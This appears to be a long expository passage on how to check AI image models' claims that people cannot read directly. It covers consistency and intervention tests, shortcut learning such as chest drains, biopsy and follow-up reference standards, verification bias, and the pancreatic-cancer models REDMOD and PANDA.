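The simplest test is whether the box is in the correct organ and on the correct side. Software can outline the organ and measure its overlap with the box. A person can check with an anatomy chart, as long as they know that the patient's left normally appears on the right of a chest X-ray. The test has exceptions because a few people have mirrored organs. A failed test is also stronger evidence that the box is wrong than that the finding is wrong, since some of MAIRA-2's true sentences had misplaced boxes.

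Size and number are almost as easy to test. Scan files usually record how many millimetres a pixel covers, so software can compare the box's size with the size given in the text. A 6 mm nodule can fit inside a 10 mm box, but a 40 mm mass can't. A report of three nodules with only two boxes has either a wrong count or a missing box.

Mammograms allow a stricter test because each breast is X-rayed twice. *Act Like a Radiologist* (2021) explains that one view is taken from above and the other from the side at an angle, and that comparing them helps radiologists work out a mass's three-dimensional shape. Both views also show how far the mass lies behind the nipple. If a model's box is 2 cm behind the nipple in one view and 8 cm behind it in the other, the two boxes can't mark the same mass.

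Suppose the breast is 10 cm deep and the test allows an error of 1 cm either way. A box placed at random in the second view passes about 20% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 against random boxes. But a harmless lump is also in one place, so it passes as often as a cancer does, and the likelihood ratio for cancer against a harmless lump is 1.

*Mammography Dual View Mass Correspondence* (2018) describes a network that matches suspicious patches between the two views. It removed almost 20% of false detections while keeping detections with no match in the other view, which makes sense because dense tissue can hide a real cancer in one view. The network also compares how the patches look, so part of the gain comes from interpreting the image a second time rather than from geometry.

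### Changes that cannot happen

Suppose a model marks a building on a satellite image from June but finds bare ground at the same spot in May and July. A checker that doesn't know what a building looks like from space can still tell that the June claim is probably false, because very few buildings go up and come down within two months. The model could instead have missed the building in both May and July. The checker does need to know how the object behaves, since the same test would be useless for a ship or a methane plume, which can come and go within a day.

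A fire can turn forest into bare soil overnight, but bare soil can't become mature forest in a year. So if a map shows forest, then bare soil, then forest in three successive years, it contains an error, most likely in the middle year. Checking for impossible changes won't reveal an error if a model labels an orchard as natural forest every year, because the labels never change.

### Claims that contradict each other

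Contradictions between a model's own statements can also reveal errors. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) breaks a long image description into single facts and asks the model a yes-or-no question about each. Details the model denied when asked directly tended to be absent from the image. A checker could run this test without seeing the image.

Sometimes a single answer contradicts the question. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked medical models which finding was present on a chest X-ray. The models often chose an option such as "No consolidation", which can't be right whatever the X-ray shows, because it names an absence. (Consolidation is lung filled with fluid or other material instead of air.) In a set of 135,754 records, MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL chose such options on more than 62% of the questions about findings that were present.

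A checker who rejects contradictory reports can lose a correct answer. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares two models on the same mammogram, using a standard scale on which category 1 means normal and category 0 means the patient needs more imaging. Both models described the mammogram as normal, but InternVL assigned category 0 and MedGemma assigned category 1. The correct category was 0, so a checker who rejected contradictory reports would have discarded the right category and kept the wrong one. The contradiction did expose a real error, because InternVL was wrong to call the mammogram normal. But *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a line of such tests going back to 2019 shows that answers disagree without showing which is wrong.

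### Testing answers that nobody can grade

Fluri and colleagues looked for errors in models whose answers people can't grade. They tested the models on evaluating chess positions, forecasting events, and making legal decisions such as whether to grant bail.

| Model and task | What should hold | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | Rotating or mirroring a board with no pawns leaves the evaluation the same | 0.6% |
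| Leela Chess Zero, chess | Swapping the two players' positions leaves the evaluation the same | 0.01% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | Rewording a question leaves the forecast the same | 12.5% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | Quantities such as sports records move in only one direction over time | 16.0% |
| GPT-4, forecasts | The probabilities given for two related events obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% |
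| GPT-3.5-turbo, bail | A worse criminal record doesn't turn a refusal into approval | 5% |

The chess figures count differences of more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and the forecasting figures count violations above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bail figure is 78 of 1,560 suspects.

Leela plays chess far better than any human, but it sometimes evaluates a pawnless position differently when the board is turned around, which even a beginner can see is a mistake. Such failures are rare, and they get rarer as the engine gets stronger. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Fluri and colleagues could still find them deliberately, using an algorithm that evolved positions to make the evaluations disagree. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling did.

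Later work has applied the same idea to images. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore photographs of real rooms and answer spatial questions, some of which were linked so that their answers had to be consistent. One kind of link required a model to estimate two distances and identify the shorter one. Another required it to answer as if standing at the sofa facing the television, then at the television facing the sofa, so a lamp on its left in the first view had to be on its right in the second.

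The commercial models broke at most 3% of the distance rules but between 10% and 37% of the mirrored rules. Linked sets with all correct answers broke no rules, as logic requires, but answers could also be consistent with each other and get a room's dimensions wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 never contradicted its own distance estimates on the linked questions, although its distance estimates overall scored only 54 out of 100 for accuracy.

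Gu, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions about images and then asked about each option separately. A consistent model accepts the option it chose and rejects the rest. InternVL-3.0 got 93% of the questions right on one test, but its consistency score was only 0.56 out of 1. Consistency was a useful guide to accuracy, since on tests where a model's consistency score was above 0.3, generally more than 80% of its consistent answers were correct. A sizeable minority of consistent answers could still be wrong, and Gu and colleagues name bias in the model as one cause.

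Developers can also train a model to pass consistency checks. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) rewards a model both for correct answers and for agreement between answers to equivalent questions. If nobody knew the correct answers, only the second reward would be available, and a model could earn it by making the same mistake on each equivalent question.

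Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its failure rate on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### The ceiling

Suppose a model makes 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Another 10 are invented, with no basis in the image, and their details change from one answer to the next. The last 10 are *stable misperceptions*, in which the model mistakes a real but harmless feature for something else every time.

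A perfect set of consistency tests removes all the invented claims, which leaves 80 true claims out of 90 and raises the true share from 80% to 89%. Further consistency tests can't raise it more, because a blood vessel mistaken for a nodule passes them for the same reasons a real nodule does. It is in a possible place, has a plausible size, shows up in both views and is still there when someone asks again.

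Tests that reject some true claims do worse:

| Tests | True claims left | False claims left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Catch half the invented claims | 80 | 15 | 84% |
| Catch all the invented claims | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Catch them all but reject 5% of true claims | 76 | 10 | 88% |
| Catch them all but reject 20% of true claims | 64 | 10 | 86% |

The share reflects little of the harm done by rejecting true claims. In the last row it is still well above 80%, although the tests rejected 16 true claims to remove 10 false ones. If those 16 claims report cancers, rejecting them is far worse than keeping the 10 false ones.

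Adding more tests can lower the share of surviving claims that are true. Suppose the first of ten tests catches every invented claim, each test wrongly rejects 5% of the true claims that reach it, and the stable misperceptions pass them all. The last nine tests then remove only true claims. About 48 of the 80 true claims survive all ten tests, and the true share falls back to 83%.

The 10 and 10 in this example are made up. Consistency tests can't supply the real numbers because they can't distinguish stable misperceptions from true claims, so measuring the split requires known answers. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used trivia and science questions with text-only models. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same wrong thing.

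Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A standard detector that looks for disagreement between samples had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors, but only 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse, on the self-consistent ones. If perception models follow the same pattern, consistency tests will catch a smaller share of their mistakes as the models improve.

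A different model may catch errors that the first model makes consistently. Of the errors one Qwen model made consistently, a larger Llama model also consistently made only 9.6%. The overlap could be much greater for two models that read the same scan.

### When a repeated scan gives the same answer

REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer model, gave the same answer for 90–92% of scans when it read another scan of the same patient taken some months earlier. BMJ Group presents this as the reason the changes the model detects are a reliable sign of later disease. Mayo Clinic likewise says this stability supports using the model for monitoring and early detection.

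The agreement of about 91% between two scans rules out random noise in each scan as the explanation for REDMOD's false alarms, which occur in 18.9% of healthy people. If noise caused them, two scans of a healthy person would give the same answer only 0.189² + 0.811² = 69% of the time. REDMOD therefore seems to be measuring something that lasts for months, which could be either an early tumour or a fatty pancreas.

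How much a second flag adds depends on how often false alarms recur on a second scan. Suppose everyone in the earlier example of 10,000 people, 100 of them with cancer, is scanned twice. Assume that REDMOD is equally accurate on both scans and gives the same result both times for 91% of people with cancer and 91% of people without it.

| REDMOD's answers | People with cancer | People without cancer | Chance of cancer |
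|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the first scan | 73 | 1,871 | 3.8% |
| Flags both scans | 68.5 | 1,426 | 4.6% |
| Flags the first scan but not the second | 4.5 | 446 | 1.0% |

A second flag hardly changes the chance of cancer, whereas independent errors would have let it rise to the 13% calculated earlier. About three-quarters of the false alarms come back on the second scan, because under these assumptions most of them are stable errors. A changed answer says more than a repeated one, since it takes the patient back to the 1% risk they started with. Acting on it would clear 446 healthy people and miss four or five cancers. (If agreement is lower among healthy people than among people with cancer, a second flag is worth more than this.)

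A different answer on a second scan doesn't prove that either answer was wrong. Two scans should give the same answer only if nothing in the patient has changed, which is a reasonable assumption for scans taken minutes apart. Over several months a cancer can start or grow, and a new tumour should produce an unflagged scan followed by a flagged one.

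## Testing a claim by changing or withholding the image

A checker who can't recognise a lung nodule can still black out the box that supposedly contains one, run the model again and see whether it makes the same claim. In an *intervention test* like this, the checker changes, hides or withholds part of the input and compares the answers. The test can expose a claim that doesn't depend on the evidence it cites, even if the model repeats the claim steadily enough to pass every consistency test.

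### Four interventions

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is there a nodule on this X-ray?" and draws a box. The checker keeps the question fixed and runs the model four more times.

| What the checker does | Telling result | What the result refutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Withholds the image | Still "yes" | The answer needed an image |
| 2. Swaps in another patient's X-ray | Still "yes" | The answer needed this patient's image |
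| 3. Restores the original and blacks out the cited region | Still "yes" | The answer needed the cited region |
| 4. Blacks out an equal region elsewhere instead | The answer changes as often as in step 3 | The cited region mattered more than other regions |

Step 4 is a control. A black rectangle doesn't resemble anything in a normal X-ray, so it may disrupt the model's output wherever it is placed. Only the difference between the results of steps 3 and 4 reflects what was in the box.

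One unchanged answer proves little about a model. The model might answer "no" by default when it has no image and "no" after correctly reading a clear X-ray. In step 2, the answer may stay the same because the other patient has a nodule too. Researchers therefore run each test on many cases and count how often the answers change. A claim that fails the test can still be true, because guesses are sometimes right. But if a model would make the claim whatever the image showed, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence of what the image shows.

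### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in benchmark testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. The researchers also asked Gemini-3-Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. It named a disease more often than it said "normal" or gave no diagnosis, and melanoma was among its common answers.

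Without the images, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. A small text-only model trained on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark outscored radiologists on new questions from that benchmark.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace these answers to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the answer A from the question Q and the image V. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest achievable loss is higher by exactly

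I(A; V | Q)

If nearly every training question about fractures has the answer "yes", the image adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the question already gives, so the model gains almost nothing by using it. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never learns to decline to answer.

Training on image questions can improve a model's guesses without the image more than its answers with it. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with a version given extra training on medical images and questions. Accuracy on 400 questions rose from 56.5% to 58.8% with the right image, and from 34.5% to 54.8% with no image.

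Ahmed's team retrained ten models to decline questions when the image was blank or wrong. Before retraining, the models answered 45% to 88% of such questions as though the image were the right one. Retraining lowered that to between 3% and 18%, but it also led one model to decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that did have the right image, depending on the training run. The retrained models no longer answered as though blank images were the right ones, and most of the remaining failures involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. A model can therefore pass step 1 because it has learned to recognise a blank image, which makes step 2 the more demanding test.

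### Another patient's X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems on yes-or-no questions about X-rays. Six received the X-ray and the question, while two received only the question. The researchers then replaced each X-ray twice, once with an X-ray that had the same correct answer and once with one that had the opposite answer.

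LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" every time. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new image made the opposite answer correct and 13.6% when it didn't, so it reacted to the new image without tracking the finding. The other four systems tracked the finding imperfectly. Qwen3-VL-32B, for example, changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the correct answer reversed and 25.7% when it stayed the same.

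The difference between those two rates, 22.7 points, equals sensitivity + specificity − 1 on the replacement X-rays, and it is zero when a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1. This kind of swap measures whether answers track the correct labels as well as whether they depend on the image, but only because the researchers already had a label for every X-ray. Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, since a model that received no X-rays scored 91.8% on 452 questions where the finding was always present.

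A replacement image can also be too similar to the original to show whether a model used the image. When Zafar and colleagues replaced images with similar-looking ones, models lost at most 6.5 percentage points of accuracy on medical questions, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The models may have answered the medical questions from the text, or they may have used the images but been unable to tell them apart.

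### Hiding the cited region

In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained small video models to cite a box for each step of their reasoning. They blacked out the cited boxes, then boxes of equal size elsewhere in the same frames, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

| Videos | Cited boxes hidden | Equal boxes hidden elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
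| Computer-generated collisions | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| Everyday scenes | 2.3% | 2.1% |

In the everyday scenes, hiding the boxed regions cited as evidence made almost no difference. Yet the boxes did well on the usual check, which compares them with an object detector's box for the named object. About 60% matched, compared with fewer than 20% of randomly placed boxes.

The models may have ignored their boxes or found the same evidence elsewhere. They typically cited an object in two of the 16 frames, although it was visible in 14. When the researchers hid the named objects in every frame, 10.2% of correct answers became wrong, compared with 5.5% for the control. The same ambiguity would arise with the models that predict race from X-rays, because blacking out any one box would probably leave their answers unchanged.

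In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), hiding the image regions that a model attended to most cut its accuracy from 83.8% to 36.5%, while hiding random regions cut it only to 77.7%. But editing a region can change the answer even when that region isn't evidence for it. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) describes software that searches for regions where an edit changes a model's answer. On counting questions, the software sometimes chose the background, because painting extra objects there changed the count.

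A checker could also do the reverse and show the model only the cited region. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) found that cropping medical images to a perfect box usually made answers worse. A model that fails this test may just need to see the surrounding anatomy, as a radiologist often does.

### Making a false statement true

A more ambitious test is to edit the image so that the right answer reverses. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used such edits in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* to test judges, models that score another model's reasoning about an image.

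Suppose a bar in a chart has the value 40, and a piece of reasoning puts it at 70. A good judge rejects the reasoning. The tester then redraws the bar at 70 and leaves the reasoning alone. The false statement is now true, and the verdict should change. The *Verdict Grounding Score* is

(share of verdicts that change after the edit) − (share that change after a harmless re-encoding)

Re-encoding saves the image again with the same content, so the second term removes verdict changes that were not caused by a change in content. A judge that ignores the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because its verdicts change just as reliably.

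The *detection probe* uses only the original chart. The judge scores two versions of the reasoning, one with 40 and one with 70, and the probe measures how often the judge scores the true version higher. If the two are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image does so at most half the time.

An edit can change the verdict only if it changes what the judge reads from the image. A judge that can't perceive the new bar height gives the same verdict as before, exactly as a judge that never looks would. Let r be the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, e the share of edited images, and u the share of verdicts that change after re-encoding. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's assumptions,

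detection = r

score = e − u

detection − score = (r − e) + u

So a judge that reads 80% of original charts but only 45% of edited ones, with u at 5%, has a detection rate of 0.80 and a score of 0.40. Its score makes it look far less reliable than it would be on the unedited charts it meets in practice. (One of the assumptions is that a misreading never happens to match the false value. It fails when there are only two possible values, as in two of the four datasets.)

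The audit covered nine judges, with 100 items from ChartQA, 104 from HallusionBench, 16 from MathVista and 22 from ScienceQA.

| Judge | Mean score | Mean detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
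| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 |

Detection was at least as high as the score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge followed only about 54% of the edits to features that it could otherwise read. In six combinations, the score was below 0.20 while detection was above 0.50, so an auditor relying on the score alone might have discarded a judge that does use the image. Some of those six results could be due to chance, because the detection rates have no reported margins of error.

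The most extreme case is Llama-3.2-Vision on ScienceQA, with a detection rate of 1.00 and a score of 0.00. This result is based on only 22 items, so the true rate at which the judge follows such edits could be as high as about 13%. Khanbayov and Kurban also report that scores on this dataset could change after an edit without crossing the threshold between rejection and acceptance. The zero may therefore be partly due to where that threshold lies, and not only to what the judge perceived.

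Their explanation passed one proper test and failed another. They predicted in writing that a tenth judge would have higher detection than score, and it did on all four datasets. They also expected larger changes to a chart's bars to produce higher scores, but this didn't happen for three of the four judges they tried.

### No known edit for an occult finding

Anyone can confirm that a redrawn bar is now at 70. People checked 50 edits from each of the two larger datasets and found all of them valid. Editing everyday photographs was harder. After seven rounds of fixes, only 70% of the edits worked, and the researchers dropped that dataset.

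For an occult cancer, the editor would have to remove a trace that nobody can see, and a radiologist would see a normal pancreas before and after the edit. If the judge's verdict stayed the same, the judge might have ignored the scan or failed to detect the edit, or the edit might have left the trace of cancer in place. Nobody could tell which by looking at the scans. A developer could instead alter the scan until REDMOD stopped flagging it, but that procedure guarantees that REDMOD's answer changes, even if the alteration removed signs of age and left the signs of cancer in place.

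The detection probe requires no edit to the image, but it needs scans for which the correct answer is known. For occult cancers, that means waiting for later diagnoses. Swapping in a scan with the opposite outcome has the same requirement. Hiding the region is easy, but the checker learns very little from it. REDMOD takes all its measurements inside the outline of the pancreas, so blacking out the pancreas would remove all of them, whether or not the patient had cancer.

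### A treatment trace inside the box

Passing all four tests shows that a claim depends on the cited region, but it can still depend on the wrong thing in that region.

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax already had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for untreated cases without them.

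Suppose such a model drew a correct box around the pneumothorax. The drain normally ends in the same space, so the box would contain much of it. The drain would be absent if the image were withheld or replaced with a healthy person's X-ray, hidden if the box were blacked out, and still visible if a region elsewhere were blacked out. The model would therefore pass every test, and its claim would often be true, even though it was detecting the drain used to treat the pneumothorax and not the pneumothorax itself.

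The larger air pocket in drained cases doesn't seem to explain the gap, since *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* found that CheXNet, a well-known model of this type, did poorly on undrained cases of every size. The gap varies between models. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported 0.85 against 0.77, while *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reported a smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, for a different model.

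A radiologist discovered the shortcut by noticing how many of the model's misses had no drain. Software can help with part of this work. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a program to group the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal measurements, 17% of the cases in an error-prone group had drains, compared with 84% in a more accurate group. A person still had to recognise what distinguished the groups, which might be impossible if the difference were as hard to see as the finding itself.

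Once someone suspects a particular shortcut, the checker can test it more narrowly by hiding only the drain, or by choosing swaps that keep the suspected cause the same. Lotfinia and colleagues tested the direction from which the X-ray was taken by using only replacements with the same view as the original. The gap between the two kinds of swap was then 16–34 points for the four systems that track the finding, down from 23–42. The mix of questions also changed, so the view may not account for the whole drop. For REDMOD, a useful swap would use scans from people of the same age, some of whom later developed cancer.

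### Planting a known signal

A tester can add evidence instead of removing it. Software could insert simulated tumours of known position and strength into half of a set of scans from people who stayed healthy. The tester could then check the model's claims and boxes against a record of the insertions, without being able to read the scans. Making the tumours gradually fainter, beyond what radiologists can see, would show how weak a signal the model can detect.

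Testing a model with a simulated pneumothorax is stronger than hiding a region because it checks whether the claim is correct. A model that relied on chest drains to detect pneumothorax would fail, since the simulated one has no drain.

The main risk is that the model detects the editing. To control for this, the tester can use the same software to make harmless changes in the other half of the scans. If the model flags 80% of the planted tumours and 5% of the harmless edits, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. If it flags 40% of the harmless edits, the ratio is only 2. Khanbayov and Kurban used a similar control for their own edits, and it changed eight judges' scores by an average of only 0.025. Editing traces could matter much more for a model like REDMOD, which measures fine texture.

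Even a perfect control can't show that the planted tumours resemble natural ones, because nobody knows exactly how an occult pancreatic cancer alters a scan. If the designers copy REDMOD's 40 features into healthy scans, REDMOD will detect those features whether or not they come from cancer. If they simulate a small, faint lump, REDMOD may miss it and still detect real cancers from changes across the whole gland. The controlled methane releases described earlier avoid this problem because the planted signal was real gas.

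## Confirming claims by biopsy and follow-up

A cancer that nobody can see on a scan can still be visible under a microscope. If a model reports a tumour in a normal-looking pancreas, a pathologist can examine a tissue sample, or doctors can wait and see whether a cancer appears. An *outcome check* like this gives the checker evidence they can read, such as the word "adenocarcinoma" on a pathology report, so they no longer have to judge the texture of a grey patch.

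A box can also show a doctor where to put a biopsy needle, even if a radiologist sees nothing in the boxed area.

### The right patient and the right place

An outcome can confirm that a patient has cancer without confirming that the cancer is in the marked area of a scan. 陈 (2026), in *阿里达摩院医疗 AI，十年拼出一张图*, describes a 75-year-old in Shanghai who had a CT scan to look for lung disease. The scan covered only part of the pancreas and did not include the tumour. PANDA, a model from Alibaba's research arm that looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, still estimated a 75% risk of a pancreatic lesion because the duct that drains the pancreas was wider than normal. A contrast scan then showed a 1.8 cm mass, and after surgery pathologists found that only 1 mm of it was cancer.

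The surgery confirmed that PANDA was right about the patient. But a box on the original scan could only have marked the widened duct, and a needle aimed there could easily have missed the tumour. Such cases are common on chest scans, which often cut off the lower part of the pancreas. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2023) found in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* that PANDA flagged 75% of the patients whose cancer was entirely outside the scan.

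Waiting for a diagnosis can confirm only that the patient has cancer, and even then the model's results need to be compared with chance. In the earlier example, REDMOD flagged 73 of the 100 people who were later diagnosed with cancer. A model that flagged people at random, at the rate REDMOD flags healthy people, would have flagged about 19. Some tumours may also have started growing after the scan. One later diagnosis is therefore weak evidence about what was in that patient's scan, but flagging 73 people when chance would give about 19 is strong evidence that the model measures something related to cancer.

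Confirming the place also needs a comparison, since a box that covers half the organ will often contain the tumour by luck.

### Four reference standards

Doctors have four main ways to find out whether a claim about a hidden cancer is true.

| Reference standard | Delay | Main source of error | Harm | What it can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted biopsy | Days to weeks | The needle misses the tumour | Bleeding, inflammation | Patient and place |
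| Surgery | Weeks | Only people under strong suspicion have it | A major operation | Patient and place |
| A better scan | Days to weeks | Small tumours don't show, or readers miss them | Dye, radiation, more doubtful findings | Patient and place, if the scan is right |
| Follow-up | Years | It stops too early, or a new cancer starts | Lost time if nobody acts | Patient only |

A positive biopsy from inside the box settles both claims, apart from rare laboratory errors. A negative one is harder to interpret because it only multiplies the odds of cancer by the chance that the needle would have missed a real tumour.

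Take a person whom REDMOD has flagged, with a 3.8% chance of cancer. Suppose the pancreas has ten parts, a tumour is equally likely to be in any of them, and a needle in the part containing the tumour hits it 80% of the time.

| Where the needle goes | Chance of hitting a real tumour | Chance of cancer after a negative biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| A part chosen at random | 8% | 3.5% |
| A part chosen by a pointer that is right 60% of the time | 48% | 2.0% |
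| A part chosen by a pointer that is always right | 80% | 0.8% |

A negative biopsy is fairly reassuring when a good pointer guided the choice of site, but provides almost no information without one. The doctor can get this benefit without seeing anything in the cited region, as long as somebody has measured how often the pointer is right.

Surgery gives the pathologist far more tissue than a needle biopsy does, so the pathologist can find a 1 mm cancer. However, surgeons operate only on people who already have strong evidence of disease, so a test set built from surgical patients leaves out most of the doubtful cases.

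A better scan is quicker and safer. In *endoscopic ultrasound*, a doctor passes an ultrasound probe down the throat until it is close to the pancreas. This can detect tumours as small as 5 mm, according to *Combining multimodal medical imaging and artificial intelligence for the early diagnosis*. The same instrument can guide a biopsy needle. *Prospective clinical validation of a novel artificial intelligence system for real-time detection* cites a Dutch study of 139 high-risk patients in which endoscopic ultrasound, but not MRI, found small solid masses that were early cancers or their precursors. Endoscopic ultrasound also shows slight abnormalities in up to a quarter of high-risk patients, most of whom presumably don't have cancer.

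Checking a model's claim against a better scan still depends on someone reading that scan, and the reader can be less accurate than the model. Cao and colleagues had 15 pancreas specialists read contrast scans of 108 patients with ductal adenocarcinoma and 183 other people. The model, PANDA, had only the scans without contrast. It identified about 100 of the 108 cancers, and the average specialist identified about 86. If the specialists' readings had been the reference standard, at least 14 of PANDA's correct claims would have counted as false alarms. Pathology reports showed that those claims were correct.

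Follow-up is the only one of the four methods that researchers can apply to everybody, because it requires no procedure. But whether they find cancer depends on how long they wait. Of the 219 cancers in the REDMOD study, 56 were diagnosed more than two years after the scan. With only two years of follow-up, researchers would have counted those 56 people as cancer-free.

In the example of 10,000 people, a similar split would put 26 of the 100 cancers in the third year. REDMOD would flag about 18 of them, and a study that stopped after two years would count all 18 as false alarms. The share of flags counted as correct would drop from 3.8% to 2.8%. The model's specificity would hardly change, because 18 more false alarms would add little to the existing 1,871.

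### When only some people have a biopsy

Doctors rarely biopsy patients unless a test or examination has found something suspicious. This is sensible, but it distorts the measured accuracy of that test or examination, an effect called *verification bias*.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease. A model flags 70 of them, along with 90 healthy people. Its true sensitivity is 70%, and its true specificity is 810/900, or 90%. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flagged but only 10% of the rest. Assume that the biopsies make no errors and that the 10% is a representative sample.

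| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 70 | 30 |
| People without it | 90 | 810 |
| People with the disease who have a biopsy | 70 | 3 |
| People without it who have a biopsy | 90 | 81 |

If a researcher counts only people with biopsy results, the model appears to have a sensitivity of 70/73 = 96%, because it flagged 70 of the 73 people with the disease. Its specificity appears to be 81/171 = 47%, because it left 81 of the 171 healthy people unflagged. These figures wrongly suggest that the model misses almost no cases and raises false alarms for about half of healthy people.

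The statistician Colin Begg and the physician Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that the biopsies do correctly measure how common the disease is *within* each group. The share is p = 70/160, or 44%, among flagged people, and q = 3/84, or 3.6%, among the others. The researcher applies these shares to everyone in the group, including people who had no biopsy. With F people flagged and U unflagged,

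sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × q) = 70 / (70 + 840 × 3/84) = 70/100 = 70%

specificity = U × (1 − q) / (U × (1 − q) + F × (1 − p)) = 810 / (810 + 90) = 90%

The correction assumes that, among people with the same result from the model, those who have a biopsy are no more likely to be ill than those who don't. Suppose doctors instead choose the 84 unflagged people for biopsy because of their symptoms, and so find 12 of the 30 hidden cases. The formula then estimates 120 missed cases and a sensitivity of 37%. This error is about as large as the error in the uncorrected figure, but in the opposite direction.

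This assumption is a little safer when the finding is occult, because nobody can pick out the ill people by looking at their scans. Weight loss, pain and age can still influence who is chosen, so the best remedy is to choose at random.

Even if the people biopsied are chosen at random, the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only three cases. With 3 cases in 84 biopsies, the true share of cases could be from about 0.7% to 10%, and the sensitivity from 45% to 92%. Narrowing these ranges would require biopsying many more people who are almost certainly healthy. Some volunteers might agree to a breast or skin biopsy, but few doctors would ask them to have a pancreatic one.

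Most studies therefore use biopsies or surgery for people with a suspicious finding and follow-up for the rest. This fills the gaps in the table but introduces a smaller bias. The model can be scored as correct whether or not it flags a person with a tiny cancer that would cause no symptoms for a decade. If it flags them, a biopsy may find the cancer, and if it doesn't, two years of follow-up pass without symptoms.

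### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Follow-up can test a claim only if nobody acts on the claim in the meantime. Mayo Clinic describes drugs under development that might stop pancreatic cancer before a mass forms, and a doctor would want to offer such a drug to a flagged patient.

Suppose everyone REDMOD flags takes such a drug, and it prevents half of their cancers. Only about 37 of the 73 flagged cancers then appear, while all 27 unflagged ones still do. The drug's success makes the model look worse, because its apparent sensitivity falls from 73% to 57% and the share of flagged people who develop cancer falls by half.

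When a flagged person takes a preventive drug and stays healthy, we can't tell whether the flag was wrong or the drug prevented cancer. A trial can separate the two for a group by giving the drug to a random half of the flagged people. If 3.8% of the untreated half develop cancer and 1.9% of the treated half do, the first figure measures the accuracy of the flags and the difference measures the benefit of the drug.

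### PANDA, from test set to hospital

The evidence for PANDA, a model that detects pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, changed as the model moved from selected cases to ordinary patients. The dye makes pancreatic tumours stand out, and specialists had long thought that detecting the cancer without it was impossible. Cao and colleagues trained the model on scans from 3,208 patients. Surgical pathology confirmed the lesions, and two years of follow-up confirmed the healthy pancreases. The location of each tumour came instead from a contrast scan of the same patient. A radiologist outlined the tumour on that scan, and software transferred the outline to the scan without dye.

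In the first test, 33 radiologists from 12 institutions read 291 patients' scans, which were taken without dye. PANDA identified 92.6% of the ductal adenocarcinomas, while the radiologists identified about 58% on average, and its specificity was 6.3 percentage points higher than theirs. At least a month later, the radiologists read the scans again with PANDA's probabilities and its outline of each lesion. Their average sensitivity rose by 20.5 points and their specificity by 3.1.

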